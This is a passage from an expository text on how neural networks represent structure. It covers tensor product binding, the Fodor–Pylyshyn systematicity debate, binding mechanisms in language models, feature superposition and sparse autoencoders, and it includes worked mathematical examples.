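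$$\text{John} \otimes \text{subject} = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Mary} \otimes \text{object} = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their sum, and the corresponding sum for "Mary loves John", are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two sentences now have different representations, although they use the same two people and the same two roles. To find the subject, multiply the grid by the subject vector. For "John loves Mary" this gives

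$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \text{John}.$$

The same operation on the other grid gives $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, which is Mary. The answers are exact, even though no single entry in either grid stands for John. The top left entry is 1 in both grids, and the zeros arise because John's and Mary's contributions cancel.

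The example leaves out the verb, so "John hates Mary" would have the same grid as "John loves Mary". We could add a third role for the verb, but three roles at right angles need at least three dimensions. If two role vectors aren't at right angles, the readout mixes their fillers. For instance, if the dot product of the subject and object vectors were 0.2, multiplying the grid by the subject vector would give John plus 0.2 times Mary. A corrected readout vector can remove this error as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If there are more roles than dimensions, this correction can't work for every role.

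Guarini points out that a whole structure, such as the representation of loving Jill, can be a filler. This lets the method represent phrases inside phrases, but the grids grow quickly. With fillers of 100 entries and roles of 10, a single binding takes 1,000 units, and using the result as a filler in a larger structure takes 10,000.

Systematicity is easy to achieve in such a network. If it has vectors for John, Mary, subject and object, and units that multiply and add, it can construct "Mary loves John" in the same way as "John loves Mary", without needing an extra node.

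### Composition without concatenation

Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, distinguishes two ways to build a representation from parts. In concatenative composition, the parts remain in the whole, as "P" remains in "P&Q". In functional composition, the parts need not be present in the whole, but there are general and reliable procedures for making the whole from the parts and for recovering the parts from the whole. Tensor products are one example of functional composition.

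Van Gelder illustrates this with Gödel numbers, which logicians use to encode formulas as whole numbers. Suppose the symbol for "not" has the number 3 and the symbol P has the number 5. The formula "not P" then has the number $2^3 \times 3^5 = 1944$. The formula consists of two symbols in order, and factoring 1944 recovers their numbers as the exponents 3 and 5, but neither numeral appears in 1944. Van Gelder concludes that a representation of something structured doesn't have to share its structure.

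This also limits his argument that distributed representation is non-symbolic. A functionally compositional code contains no separate symbols, but it can still carry everything that a string of symbols carries. Van Gelder thinks this gives a basis for explaining systematicity in networks, because patterns built in similar ways tend to be similar. In 1989, though, researchers had hardly begun to design processes that used these similarities. If a network had to unpack every pattern into its parts before using it, it would look like a symbol system with an unusual method of storage.

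Chalmers's experiment, first published in 1990, tested whether a network could skip the unpacking. He used a recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), a network invented by the computer scientist Jordan Pollack to compress structured data. Each word was a pattern over 13 units. The memory compressed three such patterns, 39 values in all, into 13 hidden units and learned to reproduce the original values from them. Because the compressed code was the same size as a word, it could be used as an input itself. A passive sentence like "Michael is loved by John" contains smaller groups, such as "is loved", so the memory compressed those first and then compressed the results.

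The subject, verb and object each had five possible fillers, which made $5^3 = 125$ active sentences and 125 passive ones. Chalmers trained the memory on all 250 until it could decode each one correctly. He then trained a second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive. He trained this network on 75 pairs and tested it on the 50 active sentences left out of its training. When he decoded its outputs with the memory, all 50 were correct. A network trained in the opposite direction, from passive to active, also scored 100 per cent.

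The second network never extracted "John" or "Michael". A lookup table of the 75 training pairs would have failed on the new sentences, so the network must have used something systematic in the codes. The result supports Chalmers's claim that a process can be sensitive to structure without first separating the parts.

It supports a much weaker claim about learning, as Chalmers says, because people can learn the passive without hearing more than half of all possible sentences. Each name is the subject of 25 of the 125 active sentences, so a random sample of 75 almost certainly includes it in that role. The test therefore covered new combinations of words in familiar positions, but not words in new positions. The encoder had also been trained on every sentence. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that Chalmers's memory generalized only to a limited extent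 when he trained it on a sample. The paper attributes this to the patterns he chose for the words, not the architecture, and reports perfect generalization with a different choice.

The parts of such codes can also be less clear-cut than words. *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)*, a set of lecture notes, describes a network that learned to extract all the words from a compressed sentence at once. It got every word right in 81 per cent of the encoded sentences that this network hadn't been trained on. Its mistakes usually replaced a noun with another noun or a verb with another verb, so the code evidently preserved the kind of word in each position better than the word itself.

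### Do the parts cause anything?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1990, reprinted 1991) rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. The word "Jack" is physically present in the written sentence "Jack loves Jill", so it can affect whatever reads the sentence. But a tensor product network can represent that Jack loves Jill without any set of units whose activations match the vector for Jack. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that processes that depend on structure need explicit tokens of the constituents, and that the components of a vector can't cause anything because they are only "imaginary".

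They added that a vector has no unique decomposition. For example, our grid for "John loves Mary" is also the sum of $(1,0) \otimes (1,0)$ and $(0,1) \otimes (0,1)$. Any two vectors of length 1 at right angles would give the same grid, if we use each as both a filler and a role. So what makes John and Mary the parts, rather than $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$?

Guarini accepts that the components are not constituents in the classical sense, and thinks this is why the network isn't just an implementation of a symbol system. He replies to the question of uniqueness by arguing that classical systems face it too, since "Jack loves Jill" can also be cut into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". The correct division is the one the rest of the system uses, and that system treats spaces as boundaries. Similarly, a tensor product network is wired to multiply by certain role vectors and not others.

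We can check this on the grid by removing a part. Subtracting $\text{John} \otimes \text{subject}$ from "John loves Mary" leaves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this by the subject vector gives $(0, 0)$, so there is no longer a subject, while multiplying by the object vector still gives Mary. If we subtract $(1,0) \otimes (1,0)$ instead, the readouts for both subject and object become mixtures of John and Mary. Both subtractions are valid arithmetic, but only the first removes exactly one answer. The component for John-as-subject therefore makes a specific difference to what the network does, relative to a fixed readout. Fodor and McLaughlin could still object that the four activations are the causes and that the component is our way of describing them. But a word on a page also consists of ink marks that do the causing, so they would need to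 explain why a pattern of ink can be a cause when a component of a vector can't.

They also had an objection that doesn't depend on tokens. They argued that a theory has to explain why minds *must* be systematic, and that building a systematic network doesn't explain this. Smolensky could use the same basic architecture to build a network that can represent $aRb$ only if it can represent something unrelated, such as the last of the Mohicans. Chalmers replies that this is true of brains too, since a brain with different wiring might not be systematic. What matters is whether networks of the right kind develop reliably under normal conditions, and in 1993 nobody had an account of that. Guarini replies that "connectionist architecture" is too broad a category, because the tensor product architecture guarantees systematicity even though connectionism in general doesn't.

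Guarini's reply seems fair, because the classical explanation also depends on details more specific than the general architecture. Fodor and Pylyshyn derive "the girl loves John" from "John loves the girl" by assuming that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and that any noun phrase can fill either position. A symbol system whose grammar allowed "John" only as a subject would have constituents but would not be systematic.

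The participants didn't reach agreement. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that their conclusion isn't refuted by the counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) observes that many models had appeared as answers to the challenge, but that it was generally unclear whether they met it. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) was still arguing against Smolensky, who had announced that the problem was solved in principle.

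### Binding in trained networks

Smolensky designed his network to be systematic, and Chalmers trained his on a tiny artificial language. Their work leaves open whether ordinary training leads to role binding. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) was an early attempt to find out. Elman trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, to predict words in sentences with several embedded clauses. Chalmers notes that in Elman's networks, the same word affects the hidden units differently depending on its position, so "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" produce quite different patterns.

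Patterns can differ from one another without differing systematically. In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2019) tested for a specific systematic structure. They trained recurrent networks to compress a list of digits into one vector and then write the list out again. They then fitted a sum of tensor products to these vectors, with digits as fillers and places in the list as roles. With suitable roles, the original decoder could still reproduce the lists well from the fitted vectors. But for four networks trained on natural sentences, a "bag of words", which ignores word order, approximated the vectors almost as well as structured roles did. Networks can therefore learn something close to Smolensky's scheme without anyone building it in, but the sentence tasks of the time didn't strongly favour it.

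Current language models are transformers, which keep a separate activation vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of compressing the whole text into one vector. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied how these models keep track of which items in a text are paired. A typical text states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then asks where Alice lives. They found that the vector at a name is roughly the sum of two parts, one for the name and one that marks which pair it belongs to. The vector at the country contains a matching mark. Feng and Steinhardt call these marks binding ID vectors.

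They tested this by changing activations while the model was running. To find the difference between the marks of the first and second pairs, they averaged over many texts. They then added this difference to the vector for Alice and subtracted it from the vector for Bob. The model now answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Changing the positions of the names, while keeping their marks, largely left the pairs intact. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in all sufficiently large models of the two families they studied, Pythia and LLaMA. (Researchers also add vectors to activations to steer models, which "Do sparse autoencoders recover separate concepts?" covers, and "Does a network store its beliefs one by one?" covers probes that rely on binding.)

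These marks combine with names by addition. As we saw, addition can't solve the binding problem in a single vector, because John plus the subject mark plus Mary plus the object mark gives the same total as Mary plus the subject mark plus John plus the object mark. Addition works here because each name has a separate vector at its own token. In this respect a transformer is more like the classical machine, which keeps its symbols in separate squares, than Chalmers's compressed codes are. But at each token, the name and its mark are still superposed on the same units.

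The marks are also less discrete than the addresses in a computer's memory. Feng and Steinhardt found that they lie in a continuous space, and that the model has more trouble telling pairs apart when their marks are close together. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether models find a pair by its position in a list. In a text that lists who loves which food, for example, a model might find the lover of pie this way. They swapped in activations from altered texts, chosen so that each way of finding the answer would produce a different name. Position worked well for short lists and near the start and end of longer ones, but became unreliable in the middle. There the models relied more on two other mechanisms, one that uses the paired word ("pie") and one that points directly to the answer. A model combining all three mechanisms agreed with the language models'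 predictions about 95 per cent of the time, across nine models and ten tasks.

Other work looks for roles that are independent of any particular word. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed a pattern such as ABA or ABB. They traced the solution to three groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Heads in early layers convert each token into a variable, such as "A", based on which tokens match. Heads in middle layers continue the pattern of variables, and heads in later layers find the token that the predicted variable stands for. When they transferred the outputs of these heads between texts in which the same token played different roles, the predictions changed as this account implies. This is close to the way roles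 in language are independent of the words that fill them, at least for patterns with two variables.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could welcome such results as evidence that networks need to implement symbols. They could also discount the errors in long lists, as they did with human errors on sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which they attributed to limited memory and attention rather than a lack of grammatical knowledge. But if limited memory caused the errors in long lists, we would expect the models to use one lookup procedure that fails more often as the list grows. The models in *Mixing Mechanisms* instead shift between procedures depending on where a pair is in the list, so even correct answers may not all come from the same operation.

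## How can a layer hold more features than it has dimensions?

The binding experiments treat an activation vector as a sum, with one part for a name and another for the mark that pairs the name with a country. Much of interpretability relies on a general version of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, every feature has a direction in activation space, and a layer's activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. For a layer with $m$ units and $d$ features,

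$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its direction. The vector for a French contract, for example, might be close to $w_{\text{French}} + 0.8\,w_{\text{legal}}$, with values near zero for almost every other feature.

The hypothesis is about how a layer records features, not how the network computes them. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out, the step from an input to its features is almost certainly non-linear. The hypothesis also has a weak version, on which some features have directions, and a strong version, on which all of them do. Superposition needs only the weak one. ("Are some neural contents continuous rather than discrete?" covers features that seem to lie along curves.)

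Defining a feature is harder. Elhage and colleagues settle on a property that would reliably have its own unit in a sufficiently large network, and admit that this definition is slightly circular. They don't want to count every function of the input, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" isn't. They also don't want to count only properties that people understand, since a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure nobody has noticed. On their definition, a claim about how many features a layer represents is partly a claim about how a larger network, with a local code, would divide up the same inputs.

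Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, define superposition with two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if the direction of each one overlaps with that of at least one other, meaning that their dot product isn't zero, and if a single decoder recovers the value of every feature to within some tolerance. A decoder is any procedure that estimates feature values from the activation vector. If its estimate of $f_i$ is $\hat f_i$, its accuracy is

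$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } (f_i - \hat f_i)^2}{\text{variance of } f_i}.$$

This is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average. Neither condition requires there to be more features than dimensions, but that is the case that interests most researchers. Some directions then have to overlap, because at most $m$ directions can all be at right angles to each other in $m$ dimensions.

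### Polysemantic units

Researchers began to suspect superposition because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions units in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons.

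But a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. If "French" and "legal" each start on their own unit and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each unit's activation depends on both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other.

A network has some incentive to avoid such rotations, because its activation functions apply to one unit at a time. Even so, there are several reasons why training might mix features on a unit when there is plenty of room. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network that has to multiply two numbers. Since

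$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right],$$

the network can use units that respond to the sum and the difference. A trained network with four units did roughly this, so each unit responded to both numbers although there were only two of them to represent. Training can also start with unrelated features on the same unit by chance and never separate them. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemantic units in a trained model.

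### Two features on one unit

Shi and colleagues use two small codes to show when features that share a space can still be recovered. The smaller code has a single unit and two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. One feature has the direction +1 and the other −1, so the unit's activation is $h = f_1 - f_2$. This is 1 if only the first feature is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is.

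A decoder can separate them with a ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. It estimates $f_1$ as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. Both estimates are exact unless the two features occur together. They then cancel, and the decoder treats both as absent. This happens with probability $p^2$, and the variance of each feature is $p(1-p)$, so

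$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If each feature occurs a tenth of the time, this is 0.89, and if each occurs a hundredth of the time, it is 0.99. It approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder, which can only multiply $h$ by a number and add a constant, does much worse. Its best possible $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the feature and $h$. Let $v$ be the variance of each feature. The variance of $h$ is then $2v$, and the squared correlation is

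$$\frac{v^2}{v \times 2v} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

This is the same for every $p$, because the unwanted feature contributes half of the variation in $h$ however rare both features are. A linear probe trained on this unit would get a mediocre score for a feature that another decoder recovers almost perfectly.

Sharing the unit is also better than representing the first feature exactly and always guessing that the second is absent. The alternative has an average squared error of $p$, compared with $2p^2$ in total for the shared code. With $p$ at 0.01, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

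### Three features in a plane

The other code has two units and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of any two directions is −½. If only the first feature is present, with strength $t$, the dot products of the activation vector with the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, which recovers all three feature strengths exactly for any $t$. But if all three features are present with equal strength, the directions add up to (0, 0). This is also the vector for no features at all, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

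Between these extremes, when two features are active with a strength of 1, the three readings are ½, ½ and −1. The ReLU decoder therefore finds the right two features but halves their strength. The error comes from the decoder, because the vector still contains the information needed to recover the correct strengths. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by using the three directions for red, green and blue. If each colour contains at most two of the three, its vector determines exactly how much of each it contains. If all three can be present, a dark red with a red value of ⅓ and no green or blue has the same vector as a salmon with a red value of 1 and green and blue values of ⅔.

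Whether this layer holds three distinct contents therefore depends on which combinations of features occur and how they are read. If the features occur one at a time, a ReLU is enough to separate them completely. If they occur in pairs, a better decoder can still separate them. Written words don't depend on their combinations in this way, since "red", "green" and "blue" don't cancel out when written next to each other.

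### What training produces

In both codes the directions were chosen to work well, which leaves open whether training would find them. Elhage and colleagues tested this with small networks. They generated lists of made-up features, each of which was 0 with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed each list $f$ into a shorter vector and then tried to rebuild it:

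$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, so $W^{\top} h$ contains the dot product of $h$ with each direction, and $b$ adds a learned constant to each result. Training minimized the squared errors after multiplying each by the importance of its feature, $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2.$$

With 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions, a version without the ReLU always represented the five most important features at right angles and dropped the others. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was usually present. As the features became sparser, it began to represent more than five. The less important ones shared dimensions first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, as in the one-unit code. When the features were very sparse, all of them shared dimensions.

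Elhage and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff between the benefit of representing a feature and the harm from interference. Without a ReLU, the harm always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. With a ReLU, negative interference does no harm when only one feature is present, and a negative bias $b$ can also remove small amounts of positive interference. Sparsity makes inputs with only one feature more common, so interference does less harm.

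Small cases produced regular shapes. A network with five features and two dimensions kept only two features when they were dense. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time it kept four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it arranged all five as a pentagon. Networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions formed many separate small groups, including pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The groups were at right angles to one another, so a feature could interfere only with the others in its group. One can calculate what share of a dimension each feature gets by dividing its squared length by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the features, including itself. For the triangle this is

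$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac14 + \frac14} = \frac23,$$

and for a pair and a pentagon it is ½ and ⅖.

The statistics of the data determined which features the networks represented, as well as how accurately they represented them. When one of five features arranged in a pentagon became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution was to drop it and put the other four in opposite pairs. Features that always occurred together tended to lie at right angles, or side by side if there wasn't room. If there was even less room, the network merged them into one feature that represented only their sum. So the training data can influence what the separate contents are, as well as how well they stay separate.

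Elhage and colleagues suspect that the shapes are partly a peculiarity of their model and call them almost too elegant to be true. The shapes do change with the training objective. Shi and colleagues describe a similar model with a different loss, in which large groups replaced the small polygons. The more basic result doesn't depend on the shapes: ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse. But that result comes from networks whose features the experimenters made up. In a language model nobody knows the features in advance, so researchers have to estimate their directions, which "Do sparse autoencoders recover separate concepts?" covers.

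### How much overlap is unavoidable?

For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, with $d$ larger than $m$, the squared overlaps have a minimum total:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

The triangle reaches this minimum exactly. It has six ordered pairs with squared overlaps of ¼, which add up to 1.5, and $3 \times (3-2)/2$ is also 1.5. A related result, the Welch bound, says that at least one pair must overlap by at least

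$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}.$$

With a million features in 1,000 dimensions, this overlap is only about 0.03, which corresponds to two directions 88 degrees apart. High-dimensional spaces have room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, and for a fixed amount of allowed overlap, that number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Small overlaps can still add up. Suppose a decoder reads feature $i$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with a probe vector $v_i$. The result is

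$$v_i \cdot h = (v_i \cdot w_i)\,f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\,f_j,$$

and the sum on the right is the interference. If 100 other features have a value of 1 and each contributes 0.03 in the same direction, the interference is 3, which is three times the size of a feature with a value of 1. If the contributions have random signs, they mostly cancel and leave about 0.3.

The formula also shows that interference depends on the overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's direction. With enough dimensions, the directions can overlap without causing interference. For example, let "cat" have the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", while the probe (0, 1.25) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". A network can therefore write a feature along one direction and read it along another.

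### Reading many features at once

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use this difference to separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each feature from that vector. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs for each property to hold when at most $k$ of its $d$ features are present at a time.

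For linear accessibility, they proved that a width on the order of $k^2 \log d$ is enough, and that no choice of directions and probes can do much better. Any such scheme needs a width of at least the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{d}{k}.$$

If every overlap is about $1/\sqrt{m}$, as is typical for random directions, then $k$ features produce interference of about $k/\sqrt{m}$ in the worst case. Keeping this below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ takes at least $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions, which is roughly where the square comes from. Garg and colleagues' proof is harder because it also has to rule out cleverer arrangements, in which the probes differ from the directions.

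Linear representation alone needs far fewer dimensions. According to older results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, a width on the order of $k \log(d/k)$ is enough. The decoder finds the feature values with the smallest total absolute value that would produce $h$. This only works for suitable sets of directions. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart fail if all three features can occur together, because the directions add up to zero.

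Both widths grow only with the logarithm of $d$, so either kind of code can have far more features than dimensions. The codes differ in how many features can be present at once. With a million features and 100 present at a time, $k^2 \log d$ is about 138,000, while $k \log(d/k)$ is about 920. These figures show how much a non-linear decoder can reduce the required width, but they aren't estimates for a real layer, because the formulas leave out constant factors.

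Garg and colleagues also found that adding a constant and an activation function to each probe hardly helps. A ReLU helped much more in the one-unit code, raising $R^2$ from ½ to nearly 1, because $R^2$ is an average over inputs and the two features rarely occurred together. Garg and colleagues require a small error for every possible combination of $k$ features, including those that almost never occur.

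Other results confirm that this requirement accounts for most of the extra width. Vompa (2026) shows in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that if the directions are random, a width on the order of $k \log d$ lets linear probes read any given set of $k$ features with high probability. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for decoders with a ReLU. These can identify which features are present in almost all sets of up to about $m/\log d$ features, but they are guaranteed to work for every set only up to about $\sqrt{m}$ features.

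This matters for recombination, the second mark of language-like division. Vompa's example is "Christmas", which usually occurs with "December". Overlap between those two directions may help a decoder, since each feature is evidence for the other. The overlap is less helpful for a text about Christmas in July. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes sparsity part of the linear representation hypothesis by requiring that a few features be enough to describe any one input. This limits how many features occur together, but not which ones. A code with many more features than dimensions can keep them distinct in nearly every combination and still confuse them in a few, whereas English can express unusual combinations as reliably as common ones.

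### Computing with shared features

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. It might need to compute, for instance, whether a text is both French and legal, which is the logical AND of two features. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that computes the AND of every pair of features without giving any pair its own unit. Each unit receives a connection of weight 1 from a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 from the total and applies a ReLU, so it stays at 0 unless at least two of its features are present. A decoder reads "French and legal" by averaging all the units connected to both features.

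If only "French" and "legal" are present, every unit in this average has an activation of 1. If "French" and "poem" are present instead, the answer should be 0, but units that are also connected to "poem" still have an activation of 1. Each connection is made at random with a probability of one in twenty, so these are about a twentieth of the units, and the average is about 0.05. A threshold of ½ then gives the right answer if few other features are present.

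For a fixed number of present features, the width this construction needs grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of $d$, but Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features this is already about 25 billion. The proof applies to very large networks and gives no practical estimate for existing ones.

Adler and Shavit (2024) found, as Shi and colleagues also report, that computing features generally takes more units than storing them. Suppose we want an architecture that can output any list of $d'$ ANDs, in any order, depending on how we set its weights. Specifying the list takes on the order of $d' \log d'$ bits. A layer of $m$ units feeding another of the same size has $m^2$ weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, $m^2$ must be at least about $d' \log d'$. The number of features such a network can compute therefore grows roughly with the square of its width,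 while the number it can store grows exponentially. Hänni and colleagues' construction can be narrower because it always computes the same collection of ANDs.

Training doesn't necessarily find solutions like these. Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments in which a network with 50 hidden units had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues (2025) reported that such a network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and took this as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the task also mixed the features linearly, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and trained on the usual squared errors, the network handled only half of the features. When they trained on the fourth power of the errors,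 which penalizes large errors more heavily, it handled all of them approximately. Each feature used five to seven units, and each unit contributed to ten to twelve features.

### Decodable and used

Hänni and colleagues also showed that untrained networks with suitable random weights make the AND of every pair of features readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$. This works because a wide layer contains enough random mixtures of features to approximate the AND of any pair. Mixed selectivity was useful for the coloured shapes for a similar reason, since one unit for black circles let a linear readout form a new grouping.

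So if a probe detects "French and legal" in a language model, the model may still not use that combination. It would help to run the same kind of probe on a model with random weights, since if it does equally well there, it isn't detecting anything the model learned in training. A more direct test is to change the feature and see whether the output changes to match. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did this by moving one feature's pattern of activity onto the units of another feature. In every pair they tested, the strongest output switched to the second feature. The features in this small network therefore had separate effects even though they shared nearly all their units.

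In larger networks, overlap can also make unrelated features seem connected. A later unit that reads one feature's direction also receives a little from every feature whose direction overlaps with it. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider the resulting interference weights a central problem for explaining how a model works in general, rather than how it handled one particular example.

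This interference is usually small, but an attacker can make it large by choosing an input that slightly activates many unrelated features that all push one readout the same way. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attacks that changed inputs by up to a tenth of their average size. In experiments that Shi and colleagues review, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) gave a small classifier as many dimensions as it had classes. Its directions became orthogonal, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

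## Do sparse autoencoders recover separate concepts?

Researchers most often use a sparse autoencoder to estimate the feature directions and feature values in a language model. This is a second, much wider network that learns to rebuild each of the model's activation vectors from a few directions.

A single vector has many exact decompositions. To narrow the choice, a sparse autoencoder learns one large set of directions that can describe many different vectors, using only a few directions for each.

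### How a sparse autoencoder works

Training has five steps:

1. Collect. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and save the activation vector $h$ at one layer for every token. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 500 million tokens for each autoencoder.
2. Encode. The autoencoder computes $z = \text{ReLU}(Uh + b)$, where $U$ holds learned weights and $b$ learned constants. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many latents as the layer had units, which made 73,728 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.
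3. Decode. It rebuilds the vector as $\hat h = Dz + c$. Each column of $D$ is the direction of one latent and has length 1, and $c$ is another learned constant.
4. Score. The loss adds the squared error to a penalty on the latents' activations:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

5. Adjust. Training changes $U$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this for many batches of vectors.

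Suppose a layer has two units, and an autoencoder has three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Their encoder weights are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (2.5, 2.5), with constants of 0, 0 and −12.5. For the activation vector (3, 4), the three totals are 3 − 4 = −1, −6 + 4 = −2 and 7.5 + 10 − 12.5 = 5. The ReLU turns these into $z = (0, 0, 5)$, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The error is zero, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.5. The first two latents could also rebuild the vector exactly, with activations of 3 and 4, but the loss would then be 0.7, so the penalty favours using the third latent alone.

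If the two axes stand for "French" and "legal", however, the slanted latent may only represent the two together. Using few latents per vector isn't the same as using the network's own features. ("Is there one correct way to decompose an activation?" covers the errors that result, such as splitting one feature into several latents.)

The penalty also makes activations too small. If the third latent's activation is $z$, the loss is $(5 - z)^2 + 0.1z$, which is lowest at 4.95 rather than 5. Later designs mostly try to avoid this shrinkage or to control sparsity more directly. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so that complicated inputs can use more latents than simple ones. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, below which its activation is zero. A transcoder instead learns to predict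 the output of a model sublayer from that sublayer's input. A crosscoder's latents read from and write to several layers.

Klindt and colleagues give some reason to expect sparse autoencoders to recover separate concepts. They appeal to compressed sensing, which shows that sparse coding can recover the original features, in some arbitrary order, if the features are sparse enough and a few other conditions hold. They also list precedents from long before the current work on sparse autoencoders, including a 2015 study by Faruqui and colleagues in which people had to spot the word that didn't belong in a group. People were right 57 per cent of the time when the groups came from ordinary word vectors and 71 per cent when they came from sparse versions.

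The theorems generally assume a decoder that searches for the sparsest solution, whereas the encoder above makes a single pass. Some designers defend the single pass by arguing that a model couldn't use a feature that takes an elaborate search to read. Shi and colleagues note that these designers didn't test this argument.

### Six levels of claim

A report that an autoencoder has "found a feature" can mean several things. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim:

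1. Representation. Some decoder predicts the feature from $h$ better than a guess that ignores $h$.
2. Accessibility. A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature's value to within a stated error.
3. Identification. The method recovers the feature's direction itself, apart from its order in the list, sign and scale.
4. Functional substitution. The model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces $h$.
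5. Causal deployment. Changing the feature changes behaviour through the pathway that the researchers claim.
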